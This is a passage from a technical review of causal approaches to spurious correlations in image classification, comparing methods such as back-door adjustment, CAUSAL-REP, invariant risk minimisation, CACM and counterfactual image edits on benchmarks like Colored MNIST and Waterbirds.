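| Mao and colleagues, without averaging | 97.4% | 38.8% | 71.6% |
| Mao and colleagues, full method | 82.9% | 51.4% | 77.9% |

This version of Colored MNIST has ten classes, so guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. The full method did best when the colours changed, but it lost almost 17 points on images from the original source. On Waterbirds it matched group-robust training without knowing the background of any training image. However, both Waterbirds baselines are low compared with the results of Kirichenko and colleagues.

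### Does the adjustment explain the gains?

The version without averaging achieves 71 per cent of the full method's improvement over ordinary training on Colored MNIST and 76 per cent on Waterbirds. Most of the gain therefore does not depend on averaging over many images, the step that the theorem is meant to justify. The comparison is imperfect because this version still draws one representation and one x'. If x' is a random image, a single draw is a noisy estimate of the same average and may capture part of its benefit.

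On sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, averaging mattered more. With three encoders trained without labels, the version without averaging did worse than ordinary training, while the version with averaging did 0.4 to 2.1 points better. These gains are small, and Mao and colleagues reported the best accuracy on the test images because they had no separate validation set.

A more serious difficulty is that line 3 requires P(y | z, w') for every combination of causal and spurious factors. A collection with no cows on sand does not meet this requirement, and Waterbirds meets it only narrowly. The first assumption can also conflict with it, because if Z is an exact function of W, each w' occurs with only one z, and almost every combination in the sum is impossible. The formula works only if something besides W also affects Z.

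The training procedure also leaves a gap. Because x' always comes from the same class as x, training never combines a waterbird's representation with patches from a landbird picture, but step 4 requires the network to make many predictions from such combinations.

Only the choice of patches and the small size of the network enforce selective prediction. That may be reasonable when the causal feature is a shape and the spurious one is a colour or a texture. On a chest X-ray, however, the disease could appear as a local texture while the direction of the beam affects the whole image. The method could then average out the signs of disease and keep the effect of the beam's direction.

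### Necessary and sufficient features

Wang and Jordan start from their model of annotation, in which nothing confounds image and label. The only hidden common cause is C, which they describe as the design of the image. C affects all the pixels, so grass and dogs tend to appear together.

They measure how good a feature is with two quantities. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Judea Pearl defined both in 1999. Y(Z = z) is the label that an image would have if we set its feature Z to z.

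- *Probability of sufficiency*, P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y). Among images with neither the feature nor the label, this is how often adding the feature would produce the label. It puts a number on Wang and Jordan's idea that a non-spurious feature is a sufficient cause of the label.
- *Probability of necessity*, P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y). Among images with both, this is how often removing the feature would remove the label. The feature "dog's face and four legs" scores badly, because a dog remains a dog when one leg is out of view. Wang and Jordan call this efficiency.

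The probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient for a label (PNS) is the probability of necessity times the share of images with both the feature and the label, plus the probability of sufficiency times the share with neither. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses the same combination for networks that learn new classes over time.

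All these quantities concern what would have happened to a particular image, so even experiments do not generally determine them. But experiments do give a lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(y | do(Z = z)) − P(y | do(Z ≠ z))

The two sides are equal if adding the feature never removes the label. In the bars example, editing gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the horizontal bar and 0 for the vertical one.

The remaining task is to calculate the bound without experiments. For a feature f(X), Wang and Jordan define do(f(X) = z) as holding the design C fixed and drawing the pixels from the images of that design in which the feature has the value z. They prove that

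```
P(y | do(f(X) = z)) = Σ_c P(y | f(X) = z, c) · P(c)
```

(with an integral if C is continuous) under three conditions. Pinpointability requires that the image determine C, so that C = h(X) for some function h. Positivity requires that the pixels f uses be able to take all their possible values under every design. Observability requires that every combination of values of those pixels be possible. The formula is again back-door adjustment, with a confounder inferred from the image.

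Pinpointability and positivity are in tension. It must be possible to determine C from the image, but the pixels that matter must still be able to vary once C is fixed. This is plausible if C affects thousands of pixels and the feature depends on a few. It fails if the feature is itself a main reason why pixels are correlated, because C then includes the feature. Wang and Jordan acknowledge that their method will miss many necessary and sufficient features for this reason, and mention textures and backgrounds. They expect pixels in the centre of an image, where objects usually are, to be less correlated than those near the edge. But a large object also makes many pixels vary together, so the method may miss its shape too.

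### The CAUSAL-REP algorithm

Wang and Jordan turn the bound into a training method, CAUSAL-REP:

1. Fit a model in which a few hidden numbers generate the image and the pixels are independent given those numbers. In the image experiments, this is a VAE with 64 hidden numbers.
2. Check that each image leaves little uncertainty about its hidden numbers, and use their average values as C.
3. Search for a representation f₁, …, f_d that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the PNS bounds, where each bound holds the other coordinates and C fixed. One penalty discourages coordinates that C can predict, to protect positivity. Another discourages large weights, so that f depends on few pixels.
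4. Train a classifier on the representation alone, without C.

With a linear model of the label, the quantity to maximise for coordinate j is roughly

```
(1 / 2σ²) · Σ_i ( β_j · (f_j(x_i) − average of f_j) )²
```

where β_j is the coordinate's regression coefficient when the model also includes C and the other coordinates, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Despite the counterfactual definitions, then, the linear version looks for features that still predict the label after controlling for whatever the pixels have in common.

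If a spurious and a causal feature always occur together, both are functions of C, and CAUSAL-REP should learn neither. This is sensible because the data cannot separate them, although in practice a penalty only discourages such features.

In a version of Colored MNIST with only the digits 3 and 8, shape again predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time, and the test images reverse the association between colour and label. CAUSAL-REP's accuracy stayed close to 75 per cent even when that association was strong in training, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell quickly. CAUSAL-REP's accuracy also changed little as the number of latent dimensions in the VAE varied from 16 to 256.

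The results on CelebA's photographs of faces are much weaker. Wang and Jordan chose pairs of attributes, such as arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes, and selected images so that the two had a correlation of about 0.8 in the training set and −0.8 in the test set. Across five such pairs, CAUSAL-REP predicted the target attribute with 52 to 59 per cent accuracy, 1 to 3 points better than an ordinary network. The reported spread of the figures is about as large as these gains, or larger. In two further pairs, the target was a moustache or a goatee and the spurious attribute was being male. CAUSAL-REP reached 79 and 73 per cent, against about 56 per cent for an ordinary network, but a classifier on the plain VAE representation reached 86 and 87 per cent. Wang and Jordan point out that positivity fails here, because only men in the sample had moustaches or goatees.

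One likely reason for the difference is that a digit's colour affects all its pixels, so a VAE readily assigns it to C. Bags under the eyes affect a small area and may never enter C. If so, CAUSAL-REP works on Colored MNIST because the spurious feature happens to dominate the image. If people instead labelled the colour and the shape were spurious, the same procedure could discard colour, the causal feature.

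Even a correct estimate of the bound does not guarantee good predictions on other data sets, because do(f(X) = z) depends on which images are common. If most pictures without a dog's face show dogs that have turned away, annotators still call them dogs, so the face is not necessary for the label in that data set. It would be necessary if the pictures without a dog's face contained no dogs. Wang and Jordan acknowledge this limitation.

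### Which assumptions could the data refute?

| Assumption | What one has to believe | Could the recorded images and labels refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Back-door: no missing confounder | The dataset records every common cause of image and label | No |
| Front-door: valid mediator | The image affects the label only through M, and nothing confounds the image and M | Not in general |
| Front-door: overlap | The same image can occur with different values of M | Yes, and it is false for any exact function of the image |
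| Mao and colleagues: decomposition | The labeller uses Z, and all confounding of Z runs through W | No |
| Mao and colleagues: sufficient representation | R keeps every causal distinction | Partly, if R predicts the label less well than the image does |
| Mao and colleagues: selective prediction | The network takes Z from one image and W from the other | No, because nobody labelled these combinations |
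| Wang and Jordan: no confounding of image and label | Annotators used only the image | No, but a record of how they worked could |
| Wang and Jordan: pinpointability | The image reveals the common cause of its pixels | Partly, if the fitted model leaves C uncertain |
| Wang and Jordan: positivity and observability | Every relevant combination of pixels can occur under every design | In principle, but there are too many combinations to check for more than a few pixels |

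The data can provide evidence against claims about which combinations occur, but they provide little evidence for or against claims that single out one feature as causal, as the two ways of splitting the bars into Z and W illustrate. A good fit does not show that pinpointability holds either, since a different model of the pixels may fit equally well and assign different features to C.

Some of the assumptions that cannot be tested with a single data set can be tested with new data. To check selective prediction, one could paste birds onto other backgrounds, ask people to label the composites, and compare their labels with the network's predictions. But anyone with enough labelled composites could train on them directly and would need the assumption much less.

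## Can data from several environments separate stable features from spurious ones?

Data from a second environment can answer questions that a single data set leaves open. Suppose the images in the bars example come from two sources. In the first, the hidden coin H1 decides whether there is a vertical bar. In the second, an unrelated coin decides, which is in effect an unplanned experiment on the vertical bar. The second source also has a horizontal bar in 80 per cent of its images, compared with 50 per cent in the first. If the horizontal bar and H1 cause the behaviour T, then T follows 40 per cent of the images with only a vertical bar from the first source, but 25 per cent of those from the second. If the image alone caused T, the share would be 40 per cent in both. A modest sample from the second source is therefore enough to distinguish these two models, which would be impossible with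 any amount of data from the first source alone.

### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn such comparisons into a method called invariant causal prediction. It starts from a list of recorded variables:

1. Take every subset of the variables, including the empty one.
2. Test whether the label depends on the subset in the same way in every environment, with the same distribution of errors.
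3. Keep the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

In the bars example, the only subset that passes is the horizontal bar alone. In both environments, T follows 25 per cent of images without a horizontal bar and 75 per cent of images with one. Any subset that includes the vertical bar fails, and so does the empty subset, because T occurs 50 per cent of the time in the first environment and 65 per cent in the second. If horizontal bars had stayed at 50 per cent, the empty subset would have passed and the method would have returned nothing. With a single environment, the empty subset always passes, so the method can never identify a cause from one observational data set.

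Suppose that some set S\* of the recorded variables determines the label up to noise, and that this noise is independent of S\* and has the same distribution in every environment. If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every variable the method returns belongs to S\*. This is because S\* itself passes its test with at least that probability, and when it does, step 3 removes every variable outside it. The direct causes of the label form such a set if no environment changes how they produce the label and no hidden variable confounds them with it. H1 doesn't violate this condition because it is unrelated to the horizontal bar. The guarantee holds even if the user doesn't know what changed between the environments.

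Photographs, however, do not come as a list of meaningful variables. Arjovsky and colleagues object that a causal graph over pixels makes little sense, and that the number of subsets of variables grows exponentially with how many variables there are.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Their alternative, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), learns the features as well. They motivate it with three equations:

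```
X₁ := noise with variance σ²
Y  := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1
```

X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ an effect. One training environment has σ² = 10 and the other σ² = 20. Least-squares regression gives these weights:

| Variables used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both (weight on X₁, weight on X₂) | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.05, 0.95 |

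Regressing Y on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). X₂ gets most of the weight because it differs from Y by noise of variance 1, while X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance 10 or 20. But if a new environment fixes X₂ at a million, the regression fitted with σ² = 10 predicts a Y of about 909,000, whatever Y is. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments.

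Pooling the environments would keep a large weight on X₂. Minimising the error in the worst environment would too, since Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. Invariant causal prediction fails because the variance of the noise in Y doubles from one environment to the other, which makes even the correct subset fail the test.

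IRM asks for a representation Φ on which one and the same classifier w is the best possible in every environment. With R_e for the average error in environment e, the objective is:

```
minimise over Φ and w:   Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)
subject to:              for every training environment e,
                         no other classifier on Φ has a lower R_e than w
```

For the usual loss functions, the condition means that the average label for a given value of the representation is the same in every environment. Checking it exactly would require solving a separate training problem per environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself, multiplies it by a single number w, and adds a penalty:

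```
minimise over Φ:   Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]
```

A slope of zero means that slightly scaling all predictions up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. λ sets how much weight this condition gets relative to accuracy.

The penalty works on the three equations. For a prediction aX₁ + bX₂ and squared error (halved, as is customary), write s = a + b. The slope is then

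σ²·(s² + b² − s − b) + b²

It can be zero for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 and s is 0 or 1. That leaves the constant prediction 0 and X₁ with weight 1, and X₁ has the lower error.

On Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than shape in training and the test environment reverses colour, Arjovsky and colleagues report:

| | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
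|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM, practical version | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

IRM's accuracy comes close to that of a network trained on images without colour. But as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, IRM's settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by their accuracy in the test environment, an advantage that ordinary training did not have.

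Colored MNIST has no hidden confounder, but some of Arjovsky and colleagues' simulations with numerical variables do. In those simulations, IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ordinary training or invariant causal prediction. Their theorem doesn't explain this result because it requires the noise in the label to be independent of the causal features.

### Too few environments

Two environments are enough in the three-equation example because it has only one misleading variable. With two misleading variables, a combination of them can look invariant. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, equally often, and two misleading features depend on it, each with independent noise of variance 1. For label +1, the features average 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. For label −1, the signs flip. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but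 their sum averages 3 or −3 in both, always with variance 2. The sum therefore meets IRM's invariance condition, and its sign gives the right label 98 per cent of the time. In a new environment where the averages have the opposite signs, it is right 2 per cent of the time. A third training environment with averages of 2 and 2 would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because it would average 4 or −4 there.

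Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general version, assuming that the pixels are a linear function of the hidden features, that the representation is linear and that data are unlimited. Apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the ideal invariant predictor if there are more environments than environment-dependent feature dimensions. If the number of environments is equal to or smaller than the number of these dimensions, the best solution to the IRM problem uses the unstable features and has a lower training error than the ideal predictor. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more environments, about d − r + d/r for d pixels and a representation of rank r, or 100 when d = 100 and r = 10. Nobody knows how many unstable dimensions a photograph has, but Zech and colleagues had data from three hospital systems in their chest X-ray study, and hospitals seem unlikely to differ in fewer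 than three ways.

For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on images close to the training environments, and all features on other images. On the training data, it differs from the ideal predictor for an exponentially small share of images, which barely changes the IRM penalty. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every image. If the correlations there are reversed, it can be wrong almost all the time. This proves that such a predictor exists, but doesn't prove that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that hardly overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them.

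### Invariant but not causal

Extra environments do not help if the spurious association is the same in all of them. Suppose that in every country that supplies photographs, 90 per cent of cows and the same small share of camels stand on grass. Grass is then as stable a feature as the shape of the cow. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, mention shared acquisition processes, background patterns and preprocessing as sources of this stability. They propose replacing one segment of a representation at a time and checking whether the classifier still gives the right label. This test shows which segments the classifier uses, but not whether they are spurious, because a classifier that relies on grass would also fail when the grass segment is replaced.

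Effects of the label can be invariant too. The shadow on the X-ray in the earlier example appears with a fixed probability in patients with pneumonia and a lower fixed probability in others. If pneumonia is equally common in every hospital, the probability of disease given the shadow is the same everywhere, so the shadow passes IRM's test even though it does not cause pneumonia. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the invariant features in their model could be either causes or effects of the label. A diagnostic classifier can benefit from using both, but this means we cannot infer the direction of causation from invariance. Bing and colleagues have proved that invariance does not uniquely determine the hidden variables behind an image either, though data from several environments can help recover them under further assumptions.

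### The gap between IRM and its practical version

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two numbers, each +1 or −1. The shape disagrees with the label in 10 per cent of cases everywhere. The colour disagrees in 20 and 25 per cent of cases in the two training environments and in 90 per cent in the test environment. They compute the solutions exactly, for squared error, without sampling noise:

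| | Ordinary training | IRM, full objective | IRM, practical condition | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if shape and colour both indicate +1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Prediction if shape indicates +1 and colour −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Error, first training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Error, second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
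| Error, test environment | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The practical condition (a slope of exactly zero) leads to more reliance on colour than ordinary training does. It requires only that the average of (prediction − label) × prediction be zero in each environment, whereas the full objective has to hold separately for every value of the representation. Here both parts of the average change linearly with the reliability of the colour, so a predictor that meets the practical condition in two environments meets it in all of them. Adding environments therefore cannot remove the bad solution, and IRM still selects it as long as it has the lowest average training error.

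All three trained predictors follow the shape whenever the two features disagree, so they are equally accurate, and the failure is in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRM did about as badly as ordinary training. In the original version, which has 25 per cent noise in the shape, the practical condition leads to the right predictor.

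In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) trace the problem to the same equation, which compares each environment with a quantity that varies between environments. They instead require the average prediction for a given label to be the same in every environment. This constraint compares the environments directly, and in linear problems it removes every spurious dimension if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. It assumes that the labels are equally common in every environment. It also replaces invariance of the label given the feature with invariance of the feature given the label, and which of these holds depends on how the data were generated.

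### Different graphs call for different penalties

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) make that dependence explicit in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They assume that the causal features produce the label, and that some attribute such as colour or lighting also affects the image. What a good representation should satisfy then depends on how the attribute is related to the label:

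| Relation between label and attribute | Are causal features and attribute independent overall? | Are they independent among images with the same label? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The label causes the attribute | No | Yes |
| A hidden common cause | Yes | No |
| Selection of images by label and attribute | No | Yes |

Colored MNIST belongs in the second row. Shape and colour indicate the same label in 67.5 per cent of the pooled training images, so a penalty on any overall dependence between representation and colour would discourage the representation from using shape. However, shape and colour are independent among images with the same label.

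The bars example belongs in the third row. Separate coins determine the two bars, so the bars are independent overall. But among the images that T follows, 86 per cent of those without a vertical bar have a horizontal one, compared with 69 per cent of those with a vertical bar. When T occurs without a vertical bar, H1 cannot have contributed, which makes a horizontal bar more likely. The penalty that suits Colored MNIST would therefore push a network away from the causal feature here.

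Kaur and colleagues use this to prove that no single independence condition holds in all four cases, so any method with one fixed independence penalty fails on some data set. If the causal features differ between environments, only the conditions within each environment still hold. In the cow example, region influences both animal and ground, so the two are independent only within a region.

Their own method, CACM, asks the user which row applies and penalises the corresponding dependence. They tested it on Colored MNIST, on small NORB (photographs of toys, with lighting tied to the category) and on Waterbirds:

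| | Colored MNIST | Small NORB | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Group-robust training | 33.9% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 85.4% | 84.5% |

On small NORB, accuracy was 72.7 per cent when independence was required overall, 79.7 when it was required for each label, and 85.4 when it was required for each label within each environment. This is the best evidence that the choice of condition matters, because nothing else changed. The comparison with the other methods is less fair, since CACM also uses the attribute of each training image. All the methods used validation images from the test distribution. In each of these three tests the label determines the attribute, so none of them shows how well CACM works on images when the two share a hidden common cause.

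In general, the user cannot tell from the data alone which row applies. Kaur and colleagues give tests for this that work when every attribute is recorded and the causal features do not vary with the environment. Otherwise, someone has to know where the association came from. CACM also cannot remove the influence of an unrecorded attribute.

### Group-robust training

Group-robust training, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the error on whichever group currently has the largest error. It does not search for causal features. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a toy case that shows how this differs from ordinary training. One predictor errs 30 per cent of the time in every environment, while another never errs in half the environments and errs 50 per cent of the time in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error is only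 25 per cent, whereas a method that minimises the worst-case error selects the first.

Which rule the worst-case criterion favours depends on how the training data are grouped. If the groups in Colored MNIST are the two training environments, it favours colour, because the colour rule errs in 20 and 10 per cent of cases and the shape rule in 25 per cent of both. If the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, it favours shape. The colour rule is always wrong in the two groups where colour and label disagree, while the shape rule errs in 25 per cent of every group, and no classifier can do better in the worst of them. But this grouping is possible only if someone already suspects colour and has labelled it in each training image.

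This information is available for Waterbirds, and the method works well there. With features such as compression traces or the position of a metal token on an X-ray, a team would have to discover the feature before it could define the groups.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight methods for learning from several environments. They used seven image collections, gave every method the same 20 random draws of settings per test and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. Each collection took turns holding out one environment for testing. The table gives the average accuracy on held-out environments, depending on which images served to choose the settings:

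| | Ordinary training | IRM | Group-robust (groups = environments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Settings chosen on training environments* | | | |
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Beery and colleagues' wildlife cameras | 47.2% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| All seven collections | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| *Settings chosen on the test environment* | | | |
| Colored MNIST | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |
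| All seven collections | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. On Colored MNIST, IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers could use the test environment to choose settings. This makes sense because validation images from the training environments reward the use of colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

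The averages are limited evidence of how well methods handle spurious features. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment changes how images relate to labels. In the others, it mostly changes what the images look like, for example from photographs to sketches. A method could therefore be good at discarding confounded features and still gain little on those datasets.

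Five years later, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that methods of this type still did not consistently beat ordinary training, whereas averaging a network's weights over different points of its training did so by a wide margin. They suspect that penalties for invariance can discard information about the causal features. If horns are enough to recognise every cow in the training environments, a representation that keeps only the horns is invariant and accurate there, but it fails on cows without horns. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) also treat well-tuned ordinary training as the standard to beat. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no other training objective was significantly better than ordinary training,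 and the closest gained 0.8 points. That study used phone sensors and networks trained from scratch, so it is weak evidence about images.

Work on images has moved to large pretrained models. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel, describes a shift from learning general features from the training environments to preserving those that a pretrained model already has. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) also starts from pretrained networks such as CLIP's. Direct tests of IRM or group-robust training on the strongest of these models appear scarce. Pretraining may well have reduced the need for such methods in handling new image styles, but CLIP's own training data contain spurious correlations and are not sorted into environments.

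## Can edited or augmented images stand in for experiments?

Researchers without data from a second environment can try to create one by altering their existing images. An edit that changes only one feature of an image is an intervention on that feature. What they can learn from such an edit depends on where the outcome comes from.

If the outcome is the output of a trained network, editing an image is a proper experiment on that network. The output depends only on the pixels, so no hidden variable can confound the relationship between image and output, and the only doubt is what the edit changed. If people label the edited image, the edit is an experiment on how people label.

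People who retrain a network on edited images usually copy the labels from the originals, so they don't observe how the edits affect the labels. Suppose someone adds or removes vertical bars at random in the bars example and keeps the recorded value of T. Among images without a horizontal bar, T now occurs 25 per cent of the time, with or without a vertical bar. That is correct if the vertical bar is spurious. If the image alone causes T, the true figures are 40 per cent with the bar and 10 per cent without it. A network trained on these images will ignore the vertical bar in both cases, so copying labels assumes that the feature is spurious and cannot test whether it is.

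### Augmentation as a change of style

The cheapest edits are augmentations, such as random crops and colour changes. Contrastive learning makes two altered versions of each image and trains a network, without labels, to give both a similar representation while keeping different images apart. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) ask what such a network encodes. They divide the hidden variables into content c, which augmentation never changes, and style s, which it may change. Content can influence style, but not the reverse. With f as the mixing function:

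```
original image:    x  = f(c, s)
augmented image:   x' = f(c, s')
```

An augmented image then shows what the picture would have looked like if something had disturbed its style. The network g outputs as many numbers as content has dimensions, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

```
average of ‖g(x) − g(x')‖²  −  entropy of g(x)
```

The theorem states that at the minimum, g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The representation therefore keeps all the information about content, and style affects it in no other way. The assumptions are:

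- The mixing function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The hidden variables are continuous, with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere.
- Augmentation leaves content exactly as it was.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and its new value can fall anywhere in some neighbourhood of the old one.
- The number of content dimensions is known, data are unlimited, and training reaches the global minimum.

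The first term of the objective is zero only if g does not depend on anything that augmentation can change. The entropy term is largest when the outputs spread evenly over their range, so g cannot give every image the same output and must depend on all of the content. A common contrastive loss approximates this objective when each image is contrasted with many others.

"Content" here means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged, which may not be what causes the label. Crops and colour changes do not turn a meadow into a beach, so grass texture counts as content and the network is expected to keep it. Conversely, a causal feature becomes style if the augmentation alters it. Discarding colour is right for Colored MNIST, but in photographs of skin it could remove a symptom.

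von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered images they made of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a cow. The class of an object influences its position, rotation and hue. Hares, for example, tend to match the colour of their surroundings. The table shows how well simple models could predict each hidden variable from the learned representation, where 1 is perfect. For the class, guessing would give about 0.14.

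| How the two versions of an image differ | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation of the whole image | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Small crops and colour changes | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Hidden hues changed directly | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
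| Hidden rotation changed directly | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.97 |

Colour changes removed the object's hue, as the theorem predicts, so this representation would be of little use for sorting objects by colour. None of these alterations changes the class, so the theorem also predicts that the representation should keep the class in every row. But with small crops alone, the network kept the background hue and lost the class entirely. Probably the hue was an easy way to match two crops of the same picture, and the network learned the class only once colour changes had made the hue useless.

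Changing the hidden variables directly preserved the class every time, which suggests that the pixel operations caused the problem. von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that such operations often change several hidden variables together and produce images unlike any in the dataset. Rotating the whole picture, for instance, also moves the object. Augmentation can still weaken a feature that someone suspects is spurious, as blur and colour changes did with camera traces.

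### Steering an image generator

Crops and colour changes cannot move a ladle from a hand to a bed. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, used an image generator for such changes, two years before the same lead author's work on causal transportability. In their graph, a hidden confounder C influences both the label Y and the nuisances Z, such as background and viewpoint. The nuisances and the object's own features F produce the image X, which in turn influences the label:

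```
C → Z → X ← F
C → Y
X → Y
```

Setting Z at random removes the arrow from C to Z, so P(Y | X) then equals P(Y | do(X)). The procedure is:

1. Choose a class and generate an image of it with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet.
2. Find the 60 directions along which the generator's internal features vary most. Many of these correspond to changes of viewpoint or background.
3. Move a random distance along one of them, following the same rule for every class, and generate the altered image.
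4. Train a classifier on the altered images together with the original photographs.

They tested the classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken with deliberately varied backgrounds, contexts and viewpoints. A standard ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet with extra augmentation reached 37.4 per cent accuracy. Adding ordinary BigGAN images lowered this to 36.4 per cent, while adding steered ones raised it to 39.2 per cent. Also transferring the style of the steered images to real photographs gave 39.4 per cent, still only two points above the augmented network. The difference between ordinary and steered samples is the best evidence that steering matters, because ordinary samples reproduce the correlations in the generator's training data.

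The theory offers little reassurance when the intervention is incomplete. Mao and colleagues prove that if z is the part of the nuisances one controls, then

P(x, y | z) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y | z) + 1 − P(x | z)

The bounds are 1 − P(x | z) apart, which is close to 1 because any single image has a tiny probability. The best reported setting gave an estimated log P(x | z) of −5.162. If this is the natural logarithm of a probability, the bounds are 0.994 apart and rule out almost nothing. The starting image is also a problem, because a generated ladle may already come with a hand, and a random step from that image weakens the association but may not remove it.

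### Edits as tests of a classifier

Edited images are easier to use for testing a finished classifier than for training one, because the outcome measured in a test is the classifier's own output. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator that can change the view of a chest X-ray (the direction the beam passed through the patient). They trained ten classifiers to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) on data in which view and effusion were correlated to different degrees.

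Changing the view altered 11 per cent of predictions when the training data had no such correlation and 47 per cent when the correlation was strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so the edits revealed a shortcut that ordinary testing missed.

The edits were imperfect. In the main evaluation of the generator, a separate classifier detected the new view in 99.6 per cent of images edited to change the view, but another classifier detected the original effusion status in only 72.6 per cent of them. The second classifier's errors may explain some of that loss, but some edits probably altered signs of the disease. A single figure such as 47 per cent is therefore hard to interpret. The rise from 11 to 47 per cent is much better evidence, because the same kind of edit had a larger effect on classifiers trained on more biased data.

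Without such a series of classifiers, a tester needs control edits. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) searched for shortcuts by measuring how much an edit changed a classifier's score. When Alavi compared this change with the effect of simple pixel changes, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. It flagged none when the comparison was with the effect of placebo edits. Large edits can evidently change the score whether or not they change the suspected feature.

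Current image editors need similar checks:

- *Following instructions.* Flux Kontext does not always make the requested edit, so *SafetyPairs* (2025) has a second model answer questions about what should have changed and what should not.
- *Changes elsewhere.* *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses FLUX.2 and Gemini Image to test models that answer questions about pictures, and measures whether the changed pixels lie within the intended object.
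- *Traces of the generator.* *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has Gemini redraw the unedited images too, so that both versions come from the same generator.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, might seem to undermine all such tests, because the subtitle announces that classifiers keep using visual cues after their removal. Their experiment runs a network on an image and on a copy without the cue, such as a bird's background. At one layer, they take the internal values at the cue's location from the second run and insert them into the first. They then calculate

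```
W = (original score − score after the replacement)
    / (original score − score for the image without the cue)
```

W is high in early layers. In 86 to 93 per cent of cases it eventually falls and stays low, typically from about 60 per cent of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue has spread to other locations, so replacing the values at the original location no longer undoes the cue's effect.

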